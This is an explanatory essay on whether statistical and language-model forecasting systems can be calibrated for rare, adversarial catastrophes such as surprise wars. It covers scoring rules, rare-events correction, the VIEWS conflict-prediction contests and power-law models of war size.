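# Can learned forecasting systems be calibrated for rare, adversarial catastrophes?

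## What calibration means, and what makes an event rare, adversarial or catastrophic

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible future event, such as rain in Denver tomorrow, a coup before the end of the year, or more than a hundred battle deaths in some country next month. Weather services have issued these forecasts for decades. Governments and international organisations now also ask for them about armed conflict, and can get them from learned forecasting systems, which derive probabilities from patterns in data. Some of these systems are statistical models trained on records of past violence. Others, called AI forecasters, are language models, usually with access to a search engine, that answer questions about the future with a probability.

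Forecasts of 1% are calibrated if the event follows about one in a hundred of them. Anyone who acts on such a forecast needs to know whether to take the figure at face value. Weather forecasters can check their calibration easily because they make a new forecast every day and see the outcome the next day. Wars and nuclear strikes happen too rarely for such routine checks, and the people who initiate them may know what the forecaster expects.

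### Calibration, discrimination and the single case

Write F for the stated probability and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

P(Y = 1 | F = p) = p.

A forecasting system is calibrated if, among all the cases where it forecasts 30%, the event happens in 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined this property as a long-run proportion and pointed out that it doesn't require knowing the "true" probability of rain on a particular day or finding a set of days alike in every respect. The cases can be very different, so a 1% forecast for a coup and a 1% forecast for an earthquake count toward the same proportion.

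We can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's calibration from a single outcome. If a forecaster gave an invasion a 1% chance and it happened, the forecast may have been a mistake, or this may have been the one case in a hundred. *The calibration question* (1984) objects that long-run frequencies have no bearing on the probability of any one event, and proposes treating calibration as a property of a forecaster's entire body of opinion. That seems right, but a body of opinion can be calibrated as a whole and badly wrong in one part. Suppose a system gives a 1% chance to a thousand events, 900 about everyday politics and 100 about the start of a war. If five of the political events and five of the wars happen, the total is ten in a thousand, which matches the forecasts, but wars began five times as often as the system predicted. Dawid's test is stricter for this reason, and requires the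 average forecast to match the observed frequency on any set of cases chosen using only information available before the outcomes.

A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Suppose wars begin in ten of 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). A forecaster who states the base rate of 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a foreign ministry could not use those forecasts to tell which countries are at greater risk. *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*, by Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov, describes a more extreme case, in which an event happens on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. Forecasting 50% every day is calibrated in the long run but "virtually useless", because anyone who noticed the pattern could alternate between 100% and 0%.

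The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A *sorting* forecaster states 4% for 200 of the country-years, where eight wars begin, and 0.25% for the other 800, where two begin. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average forecast is 3.25% where a war begins and 0.98% where none does. For the constant forecaster, both averages are 1%. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, measures discrimination by the variance between these two averages. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), the constant base-rate forecast is the only calibrated forecast with no discrimination. So a calibrated forecaster that varies its forecasts must have some discrimination.

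A forecaster can also rank cases well without being calibrated. An *exaggerating* forecaster might make the same split into 200 and 800 country-years but state probabilities of 20% and 1.25%, which are five times too high. It still ranks the cases as well as the sorting forecaster does.

### Scores that combine the two

The usual way to grade forecasts is a scoring rule, a penalty computed from the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². A forecast of 20% costs (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not, so lower is better. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, trace the best-known way of taking the average Brier score apart to Murphy in 1973:

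Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the parts, we group the cases by the stated probability p, and write q for the observed frequency in a group and r for the frequency over all cases. Reliability is the average of (p − q)². Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the average of (q − r)², which grows as the observed frequencies of the groups differ more. Uncertainty is r(1 − r) and depends only on the events. The results for the three forecasters above are as follows.

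| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1% always) | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Sorting (4% or 0.25%) | 0 | 0.000225 | 0.0099 | 0.009675 |
| Exaggerating (20% or 1.25%) | 0.0052 | 0.000225 | 0.0099 | 0.014875 |

The exaggerating forecaster can tell dangerous country-years from safe ones, yet it scores worse than the constant forecaster, which cannot. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general condition that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The sorting forecaster meets this condition, but a sixteenfold difference in risk between its two groups improves its score by only about 2%, because differences in Brier score become small at low probabilities.

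The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating what it believes. If it believes q and states p, its expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against the linear score, an intuitive but improper rule under which the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes that an attack has a 1% chance and states p expects a score of 0.01p + 0.99(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0. A system trained or rewarded under this rule would learn to give every rare catastrophe a probability of zero.

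The log score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 20% scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not. A forecast of zero for an event that then happens scores infinity.

Quantities such as a death toll need a score for whole distributions. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, starts from F(x), the stated probability that the outcome will be x or less, and adds up the squared gap between forecast and fact over all thresholds x:

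CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Each threshold amounts to a yes-or-no question (will there be at most 50 deaths?), so the CRPS is a Brier score summed over every such question. The result comes in the units of the outcome, here deaths, and for a forecast that names a single number it reduces to the ordinary absolute error.

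*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), which announces a contest in forecasting battle deaths, gives the example of a forecast that puts 90% on no deaths and 10% on 101 deaths. If nobody dies, its CRPS (lower is better) is 0.1² × 101 = 1.01; if 101 people die, it is 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. A second forecast, with 50% on no deaths and 50% on 120, scores 30 in either case. Over one quiet month and one violent one, the second forecast scores better, averaging 30 against 41.41. But the ranking depends on how often the violent month comes. If it comes one month in ten, as the 90/10 forecast implies, that forecast averages 9.09, better than 30, and nine tenths of its penalty comes from the one violent month. Over ten months, the same forecast would average 1.01 if there happened to be no violent months and 17.17 if there were two.

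### Two families of learned system

Models trained on event records are the older family. Thirteen teams entered the VIEWS (Violence Early Warning System) contest, with models including random forests, Markov models and transformers. The models are trained on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a register of deaths in organised violence, and some also use inputs such as topics extracted from news reports. Each row of data covers one month in either a country or a grid cell of roughly 55 by 55 kilometres, and for each row the model returns a distribution over the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues asked for distributions because single-number predictions cluster around "no violence" in places that have been peaceful so far, where a warning would be most useful.

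AI forecasters work from text and can take any question that someone can put into words. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three main parts: a language model that searches news sources, a supervising model that reconciles several forecasts of the same event, and a statistical correction for the biases of language models. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) specifies a similar system in more detail. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a search engine, works through each question five times, in up to ten steps each time, and the system averages the five probabilities on the log-odds scale. A fitted curve then shifts the average towards the frequencies observed on other questions, a technique known as Platt scaling. The two families overlap in places, because the language model receives a base rate on questions about data series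 and the market price on questions that a prediction market covers, and a simple nearest-neighbour method replaces it for one economic database.

On ordinary questions, these systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that benchmark, found no statistically significant difference between several models and superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain.

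The final correction step uses an old idea. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster whose "30%" is followed by rain only 20% of the time, so the next "30%" is read as 20%. Fitting the correction curve requires questions with known answers, and the curve can correct only the errors found on those questions. Better language models will not remove this limitation. If a system's forecasts are too low for everyday events and too high for invasions, a single curve fitted mostly to everyday events will raise the invasion forecasts even further.

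### Three separate difficulties

"Rare, adversarial catastrophe" bundles together three problems that can occur apart.

Centuries may pass between earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more on a particular fault, so the local record might hold one or two cases or none. Although rarity limits the data, forecasts don't change how the fault behaves, and the same physics governs it today as in 1700. Seismologists can therefore pool data from faults around the world and extrapolate from the many small earthquakes to the few large ones.

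Whether an event counts as rare depends on how the record is divided. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a conflict-forecasting paper, reports that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. In the VIEWS data, which cover conflicts involving a state, 87% of country-months have no deaths. In the grid-cell data that *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) used for training, fewer than 0.4% of cells have any deaths in an average month. Violence looks common in the first figure and very rare in the last, but dividing the map into smaller cells only adds zeros to the record. Rarity hurts a learned system when the whole record contains few occurrences, which is true of wars between great powers but not of battle deaths in general.

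Phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, is the opposite case. Enormous numbers of examples arrive every day, so there is plenty of training data. But the senders change their wording once a filter starts to catch it, and a message type that was harmless 98% of the time last month may be mostly fraud this month. An adversary thus removes stability, the assumption that past frequencies carry over. The remedy is to update the filter quickly. Most misses do little harm and each one becomes a training example, so the filter can be calibrated again within days.

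A surprise nuclear attack would be rare, adversarial and catastrophic. The only nuclear weapons ever used in war fell on Japan in August 1945, when no other state had any, and nobody has yet attacked a nuclear-armed state with them. An attacker who wanted surprise would look for a moment when the defender thought an attack unlikely, so a low forecast would help create the opportunity. A large enough attack would also remove the chance to retrain the model on its error. Smaller disasters do provide some lessons, but they do too much harm for waiting for more of them to be an acceptable way to improve a forecast.

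Rarity, adversaries and catastrophic harm are harder to handle together than separately, because the standard remedy for each can fail when another is present. Forecasters can supplement scarce data with older records, but these are a poor guide to an adversary who changes tactics. Learning quickly from recent failures helps with a changing adversary, but a rare catastrophe has no recent failures to learn from, and the first could be severe enough to leave no chance to apply its lessons.

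### Being calibrated and knowing it

The question of whether a learned system can be calibrated for such events therefore has two parts: whether events it gives a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred, and whether anyone could find out if they do.

A forecasting system's own confidence can't show whether it is calibrated. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, must be certain of its own long-run calibration, however strong the evidence against it. Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence. For users, it means that calibration has to be checked against outcomes. The standard check is the reliability diagram, which sorts forecasts into bins and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the stated probability. This check can be unreliable even for rain forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic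 classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) took one season of daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, drew the diagram with nine, ten and eleven bins, and got drastically different results. Their remedy, an algorithm that chooses the bins, makes the diagram reproducible but can't make up for missing outcomes.

There has been no surprise nuclear attack since 1945 against which to check a forecast. Suppose one system had put the chance at 0.3% in every year since then and another at 0.03%. The probability of eighty-one years without such an attack was 78% on the higher figure and 98% on the lower. The record therefore gives little reason to prefer either figure, though they differ tenfold and would justify very different precautions. One of the two systems could be perfectly calibrated without anyone being able to tell which. A system could also be well calibrated across thousands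 of questions but far off on the few that matter most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that it is not yet known how this success decays on other kinds of question.

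## Base rates and the record of conflict prediction

Researchers have published statistical forecasts of armed conflict for long enough that we can compare some of them with what happened next. In almost every case their models could learn from, no war began, and AI forecasters face the same difficulty.

### Learning from data that are nearly all peace

In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) used a dataset with one row for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of its 303,814 rows, 1,042 (0.34%) record a war between the two countries. A model that always predicted peace would be right 99.66% of the time but would miss every war. Most of the rows also carry very little information, because they pair countries that are obviously unlikely to fight, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia.

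The usual tool for such data is logistic regression. It computes the probability of war from facts x₁, x₂ and so on about each pair, such as whether the two countries share a border:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Fitting the model means finding the weights b that make the observed record most probable. The intercept b₀ sets the general level of risk, and the other weights raise or lower it for a particular pair. Each row adds information about the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for a pair with a 0.1% risk and 0.09 for a pair with a 10% risk. If the model has any skill, the pairs that went to war tend to have higher values of p(1 − p), so one more war adds far more information than one more peaceful year. Even a huge dataset therefore contains little information about the weights if it includes few wars. King and Zeng showed that the standard method gives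 probabilities of war that are too low in such cases, and that the error can be substantial even with thousands of rows.

They advised researchers to collect data on all the wars but only a small random sample of the peaceful cases, which saves up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection and loses little precision. But a model trained on this sample will give probabilities of war that are far too high, so researchers have to correct them before using them.

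The repair follows from Bayes' theorem. Let t be the share of wars among all cases and s their share in the training sample. For a case with features x, let L be the frequency of x among wars divided by its frequency among peaceful cases. The odds of war, p/(1 − p), are then

true odds = L × t/(1 − t)

sample odds = L × s/(1 − s).

L is the same in both lines because the researcher picked cases at random within each group. Dividing one line by the other removes it:

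true odds = sample odds × [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − s)/s].

King and Zeng call this adjustment prior correction. Suppose that wars begin in 0.3% of all cases and make up half of the training sample. The multiplier is then 0.003/0.997 × 1, or about 0.003. An output of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.003, or a probability of 0.3%. An output of 90% means odds of 9, which become 0.027, or 2.6%. An output of 99% becomes 23%. In a logistic regression, the correction only lowers the intercept, here by 5.8. It doesn't change the order of the cases, so testing only the model's ranking would not show whether the correction had been applied.

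The formula uses t, the true rate, which can't be estimated from the enriched sample. It has to be calculated from a count of all cases, and it has to hold for the forecast period. If the true rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%, every small probability should roughly double too, even though nothing in the model's inputs shows the change.

Prior correction also fails if the two groups differ in some hidden way. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients have also sought medical care and had the right tests, so the model would partly predict who does those things. The equivalent mistake in conflict data would be to take wars from countries with many foreign reporters and peaceful cases from everywhere.

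Question sets for AI forecasters are also selected samples. People tend to ask whether two countries will fight when a fight looks possible, so "yes" answers are much more common than among all pairs of countries. If the question writers relied on public facts, such as troop movements, that the forecaster also takes into account, this selection needs no correction, because the probability of war given those facts stays the same. But if someone writes the questions afterwards from news reports, the questions are selected by outcome, since wars that began get more coverage than wars that did not. If 10% of such questions resolve "yes" and the true rate is 0.3%, a learned forecast of 10% should be lowered to 0.3%. Real question sets probably mix both kinds of selection in unknown proportions, so the forecasts are likely to be too high for an ordinary pair of countries, but we can't say by how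 much.

### The task force model and its decline

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built one of the best-known models on a sample enriched with onsets of instability. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democracy and genocides. Onsets occurred in 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years. The researchers had usable data from two years earlier for 117 onsets, and they matched each with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. The model used only four variables, of which the type of political regime mattered most, and distinguished the two groups with over 80% accuracy.

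Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of onsets and 80% of stable cases. In the matched sample, where one case in four is an onset, 57% of the cases it flags would be actual onsets. Among 1,000 ordinary country-years, it would flag about 15 of the 19 onsets and 196 of the 981 stable cases, so only 7% of the flagged countries would become unstable. The prior correction gives the same figure with t = 1.9% and s = 25%. In practice the share might be lower still, because Goldstone and colleagues took their comparison cases only from countries with at least seven years of stability, which leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to classify.

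The 80% also measures discrimination alone. Goldstone and colleagues used conditional logistic regression, which compares each onset with its own matched cases and so estimates relative odds. To turn the scores into predictions, they ranked the cases and set the cutoff where the two error rates were equal. They published no probabilities to check for calibration. To produce them, they would have needed a base rate, and the rate in their data fell over time. The data contain 35 onsets in each of the first two decades and 17 from 1995 to 2003, although the number of countries had grown.

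The ranking didn't hold up well either. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the model over different periods and found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the same years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it on unseen data. It did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab Uprisings did not fully account for the decline, although they broke out in autocracies and the model put the greatest risk on partial democracies with factional politics. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. For calibration, this means that even good results on unseen data are evidence only that a model works in conditions like those of the test.

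Some reported progress came from faulty tests. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined papers in which machine learning had seemed to predict civil war much better than older regression models. They found data leakage, meaning that information from the test cases had got into the training. Conflict data have many gaps, and a researcher who fills them with estimates computed from all years at once may accidentally let the outcomes of the test years into the training data. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage of the machine learning models disappeared.

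### Why onset is harder

Many conflict forecasts concern countries where people are already fighting, but governments trying to prevent violence would most like forecasts for countries still at peace. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, 2021) describes the low baseline risk of previously peaceful countries as the central obstacle. By Bayes' theorem, a warning sign that is ten times as common before violence as otherwise raises the probability of violence from 30% to 81% in a high-risk country, but from 0.3% to only 2.9% in a low-risk one. Most alarms in the low-risk country will therefore be false.

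Signs that strong are also scarce in peaceful countries. National income, terrain and political institutions change slowly, so they may help identify which countries are fragile but are little help in predicting when one will break down. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, the paper on grid-cell forecasts, past violence is often the only input that varies enough from month to month and place to place, and a country at peace has none. Mueller therefore trained a model on topics from more than four million newspaper articles, since news coverage can change before fighting starts.

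### The VIEWS contests

The team behind the VIEWS early-warning system held its first forecasting contest in 2020. Contestants had until September to predict monthly changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October to the following March. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022), the organisers reported that models could predict changes better than a baseline and that an average of all the entries did significantly better than the typical entry. But when Hegre and colleagues announced the next contest, they wrote that most of the models in the first had done worse on common metrics than a forecast of "no change" everywhere.

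These accounts share authors, and they probably differ because of the choice of metric, since the contest also used new measures that gave credit for predicting the direction of change correctly. It isn't surprising that "no change" did so well on the common measures. When most places have no deaths in one month and none in the next, that forecast is exactly right nearly everywhere, while a model that predicts deaths in the wrong places loses points for each one.

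The 2023/24 contest drew 24 entries, each forecasting a full probability distribution of deaths. The organisers tested them on each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October, and then on the real future from July 2024 to June 2025. They also scored some very simple benchmarks. The table gives the average country-level CRPS (lower is better) reported by Hegre and colleagues.

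| Benchmark forecast | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.13 | 23.02 | 32.04 | 87.34 | 120.97 | 53.54 |
| Last known month continues | 20.17 | 9.48 | 23.70 | 85.61 | 131.02 | 678.96 |
| Same country, past 12 months | 14.48 | 9.15 | 21.34 | 76.85 | 124.00 | 50.36 |
| Any country, past 20 years | 23.58 | 22.46 | 31.42 | 86.63 | 120.25 | 52.72 |

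The twelve-month benchmark, which the organisers call Conflictology, treats a country's last twelve monthly death tolls as equally likely values for each coming month. In 2019 its penalty was 60% lower than that of an all-zero forecast, which predicts no deaths anywhere. In 2021 its penalty was 12% lower, and in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did worse than the all-zero forecast. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten largest single errors of the all-zero forecast, six of them in 2022. A country's recent history therefore predicts deaths very well while its wars go on as before, but helps little when a large war breaks out or escalates.

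It can also mislead when a war stops. The penalty of 678.96 for 2023 in the second row is more than twelve times the penalty for predicting no deaths. The most likely cause is Ethiopia, where fighting was very heavy in October 2022, the last month of available data, and a ceasefire followed in November.

The contest entries had trouble beating the Conflictology benchmark. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that runs VIEWS with Uppsala University, reported in February 2025, more than halfway through the real-future test, that Conflictology led the rankings at both the country and grid-cell levels. A Markov model, which treats conflict as a sequence of states such as peace and escalation, followed closely at the country level. The period suited forecasts that rely on history because the places with the most deaths were already at war. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, these were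 Ukraine (57,166 deaths between August 2024 and July 2025), Israel and Palestine (17,427) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537).

The contest has since ended, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* reports that its tree-based models finished first among all contributions at the grid-cell level. The forecasts were made in advance, so this is a real achievement, but the models may not have beaten the organisers' benchmark. In the earlier test years, they beat the benchmarks with few exceptions, but by small margins. In 2018, for example, the main model had a CRPS of 0.130, compared with 0.144 for a forecast of no deaths.

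To test whether such margins are meaningful, the team simulated data with the same proportion of zeros. They started with nearly perfect forecasts and replaced a growing share of the forecasts for violent cells with forecasts of no deaths. Each ten-percentage-point loss of accuracy raised the CRPS by 0.018 with the 2018 share of zeros and by 0.027 with the 2023 share. The real models beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, which corresponds to about three or four points of accuracy. The same lead would correspond to more points if the simulated forecasts were noisier, as real ones are. The models' advantage is therefore probably real but modest.

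The same paper reports that in one grid cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model assigned a probability of more than 99% to no deaths, but a significant number of people died. Its false alarms mostly came from cells close to active fighting. Overall, the model was better at predicting where people would die than when.

When the team ranked the forecasts country by country, the main model came fifth on the CRPS across all countries, behind several crude benchmarks, but it had the best average rank in countries where any violence occurred. The model always leaves a small chance of violence, so in a country that stays peaceful it scores very slightly worse than a forecast of zero, and a ranking counts that tiny difference as a loss. About half of the countries saw no violence in a given year. Choosing a system by counting such wins therefore favours systems that treat rare events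 as impossible.

The contest's rules also limit what it can show about small probabilities. To avoid the log score's infinite penalties, the organisers sorted death tolls into eleven bins and added one imaginary draw per bin to each forecast's 1,000. A forecast that gives a bin no chance is therefore scored as if it had given it 1 in 1,011. This sensibly keeps one error from deciding the contest, but it also means that forecasts of "impossible" and "one in a thousand" get almost the same score. For a similar reason, the organisers tested 90% intervals rather than 99% ones, because they had found that 1,000 draws give little information about the far ends of a distribution.

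### The forecast for 2026

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users of VIEWS forecasts, though PRIO rarely learns what they do with them. In December 2025, PRIO (2025) published the system's estimates of battle deaths in 2026. The highest were 28,300 for Ukraine, 7,700 for Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 for Sudan. The deaths already recorded for 2025 were much higher: 59,600 in Ukraine, about 14,000 in Palestine and Israel by October, and about 7,200 in Sudan.

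A full count for 2026 will not exist until 2027, and even then it will be of little use for judging calibration. The published figures are averages over many possible futures, including some in which a war ends, so even if the probabilities are perfect, the figures will tend to be too low if the war continues and too high if it stops. PRIO says the forecasts tend to be conservative.

PRIO also reports that the system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. A useful comparison would be how many the previous year's list would have got right. All ten countries on the list for 2026, from Ukraine to Burkina Faso, already had armed conflicts in 2025, so none of the 2026 forecasts predicts the onset of a conflict.

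*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a rival method, ShapeFinder, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells and ShapeFinder in 8, while 7 cells actually passed that threshold. The VIEWS map looks like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. This single example was picked to introduce a competing method, so it proves little about average performance. Still, one would expect such blurring from a system that can roughly locate a war but can't predict which village will be hit next.

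### Do complex models add anything?

In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) compared autoregressive models, which predict violence from recent violence alone, with more complex models in several countries. The simple models matched or beat the complex ones, and adding structural variables often failed to improve the forecasts or made them worse. They think this is because violence is mostly self-reinforcing. It comes in bursts as the parties react to each other, while background conditions change too slowly to explain when those bursts occur.

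Complexity Science Hub's *Data-Driven Analysis Reveals Three Archetypes of Armed Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar limit, found with a different method. Kushwaha and colleagues used geography, population, infrastructure and economic data to sort African conflicts since 1997 into three types. The types were stable, but knowing a conflict's type did not improve forecasts of its severity and sometimes made them worse.

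These results are good evidence about violence that is already under way. They are weaker evidence about onset, because an autoregressive model gives the same forecast to every country with no recent violence and so can't rank those countries by risk. If extra variables help anywhere, they should help there, but peaceful countries contribute so few events that an improvement would barely change an average score. Whether the added complexity is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight one gives to those few events, and one can't determine that weight from Chadefaux and Schincariol's comparison.

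Other doubts apply whichever model is used. In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) asked what forecasters of political violence can realistically hope for, compared with forecasters of earthquakes and other events. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* cites them on two problems, that much of the data is poor and that geopolitical shifts can make old patterns obsolete. The decline of the task force model supports the second concern.

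ACLED, an organisation that collects data on political violence, published the newsletter *Early warning and fundamentals* in spring 2025. It urges colleagues to stop pretending that they can predict new wars and to concentrate on monitoring and short-term warnings. It argues that no model could improve on a casual observer's guess that India and Pakistan would soon fight. The two countries did exchange strikes that May. Even so, the newsletter makes a better case against trusting models on timing than for trusting observers, because a guess without a probability or a deadline can't be checked for calibration, and nobody keeps a list of similar guesses that proved wrong.

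Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, compared predictions that Hegre and others had made in 2011 with the conflicts of 2010 to 2018, a test that few forecasts have faced. They judged the predictions reasonably accurate, more so for major conflicts than for minor ones, although the model had missed some important regional shifts. This is partly a self-assessment, and Bowlsby and colleagues rated the same model less favorably. Both assessments could be right, because countries at war in one year are often at war in the next. A model can therefore stay roughly right about where the wars are while getting worse at predicting where the next one will start.

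### Which forecasts are calibrated?

The best evidence of calibration is for forecasts that give a range of deaths, and it applies far more to continuing violence than to the onset of violence. Researchers can produce these ranges with conformal prediction, in which they measure the errors in a model's past forecasts and set a margin wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of the outcomes. If future cases resemble past ones, the ranges will also cover about 90% of new outcomes, even if the model is poor.

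Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds only on average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when most of them are zeros. If 87% of country-months have no deaths and the intervals cover all of those, they can reach 90% coverage while missing more than three quarters of the months with deaths. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2024) addresses this by requiring the stated coverage separately for each range of death tolls. On conflict data, the method gave well-calibrated intervals across the ranges, though the intervals were slightly wider.

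That is a success, but sorting cases by death toll does not separate new wars from old ones. A month with twenty deaths may be the start of a rebellion or a lull in a long war. If onsets made up 5% of the violent months in a given range of death tolls, intervals that missed every onset could still reach 90% coverage by covering 95% of the other months. Checking onsets separately is possible in principle, but there are far fewer of them, and almost none for the largest wars.

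The difficulty is greatest for a country that has always been at peace. An ordinary Markov model estimates the chance of moving from peace to war by counting how often that has happened. In such a country the count is zero, so the model gives war a probability of zero, however tense the situation is. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, describe countries whose records contain only one state, such as peace, as a common problem that earlier work had ignored.

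The conformal version avoids this error, but its coverage can come entirely from a random draw. The method includes or excludes each possible future by comparing it with rearrangements of the country's own history, and breaks ties with a random number. When the history is all peace, the rearrangements are all alike and every comparison is a tie. A one-step-ahead forecast at the 90% level then includes "peace" with 90% probability, and "war" with the same probability. This gives the promised coverage, but the forecast would be the same for Switzerland as for a country with an army massing on its border.

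## How large the largest events can be

Even a perfect forecast of where wars will begin would leave open how many people each of them will kill. The chance of a catastrophic war in a given year is roughly the product of two numbers:

chance of a catastrophic war = chance that a war begins × share of wars that reach catastrophic size.

Forecasters can slowly check their estimates of how often wars break out, because a new war between states has begun about every two years since the 1820s. Estimates of how large a war can become depend on very few cases. The Correlates of War project, the register that researchers use most often, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war caused about 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. A system can therefore be well calibrated on the outbreak of wars and still badly underestimate the worst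 of them, particularly if its forecasts never exceed what has already happened. The Conflictology benchmark, for example, assigns zero probability to a month deadlier than the worst of the past twelve.

### Richardson's model

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a model of how often wars begin and how many people they kill. In his model, new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, so a quiet decade doesn't change the chance of a war next year. The sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the frequency of wars with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. The exponent α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

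Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted this model to the 95 wars. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars, the longest of them 18 years, were consistent with a constant rate. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law with an exponent of 1.53 fitted well, though so few wars can't rule out other curves of similar shape. Among these wars, the share that reach at least x deaths is

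P(size ≥ x) = (x / 7,061)^−0.53.

Each tenfold increase in x multiplies this share by 10^−0.53, or 0.295, so wars become 3.4 times rarer whatever the starting size. Of the wars above the threshold, 30% reach 70,610 deaths, 8.7% reach 706,100 and 2.6% reach 7 million. Quantities such as human height do not follow a power law. Clauset calculates that if the heights of Americans did, with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

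By this formula, 1.6% of the wars above the threshold reach the size of the Second World War. But the exponent has a standard error of 0.07, and small changes in it greatly affect estimates for wars this large. Moving the exponent one standard error either way, to 1.46 or 1.60, gives 2.8% or 0.9%. Moving it two standard errors gives 4.8% or 0.6%.

The result also depends on which events one extrapolates from. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that Richardson found an exponent of about 2.4 for deadly quarrels ranging from murders to events with about 1,000 dead, and 1.5 for anything larger. An exponent of 1.5 makes events that reach a million deaths 32 times rarer than events that reach 1,000, while 2.4 makes them 16,000 times rarer. A system that learned mostly from small clashes and extrapolated to larger ones would underestimate the frequency of million-death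 wars by a factor of about 500.

### An average that never settles

The average size of a war is the sum of each size multiplied by its frequency. If we count only wars up to some size M, and the exponent α is below 2, this sum grows roughly in proportion to M^(2 − α). With α = 1.53, it grows as M^0.47, without limit. If α were above 2, it would approach a finite value as M increased. A tenfold increase in size makes wars 3.4 times rarer but ten times deadlier, so each tenfold band of sizes adds about three times as much to the average as the band below it. This is an extreme case of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous events account for much of the total.

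The historical average depends mostly on whether the record includes an extremely large war. The Second World War alone adds 175,000 deaths to the average of the 95 wars in the record, more than twenty times the death toll of the median war. Most records of this length will contain too few such wars, so their averages will be too low.

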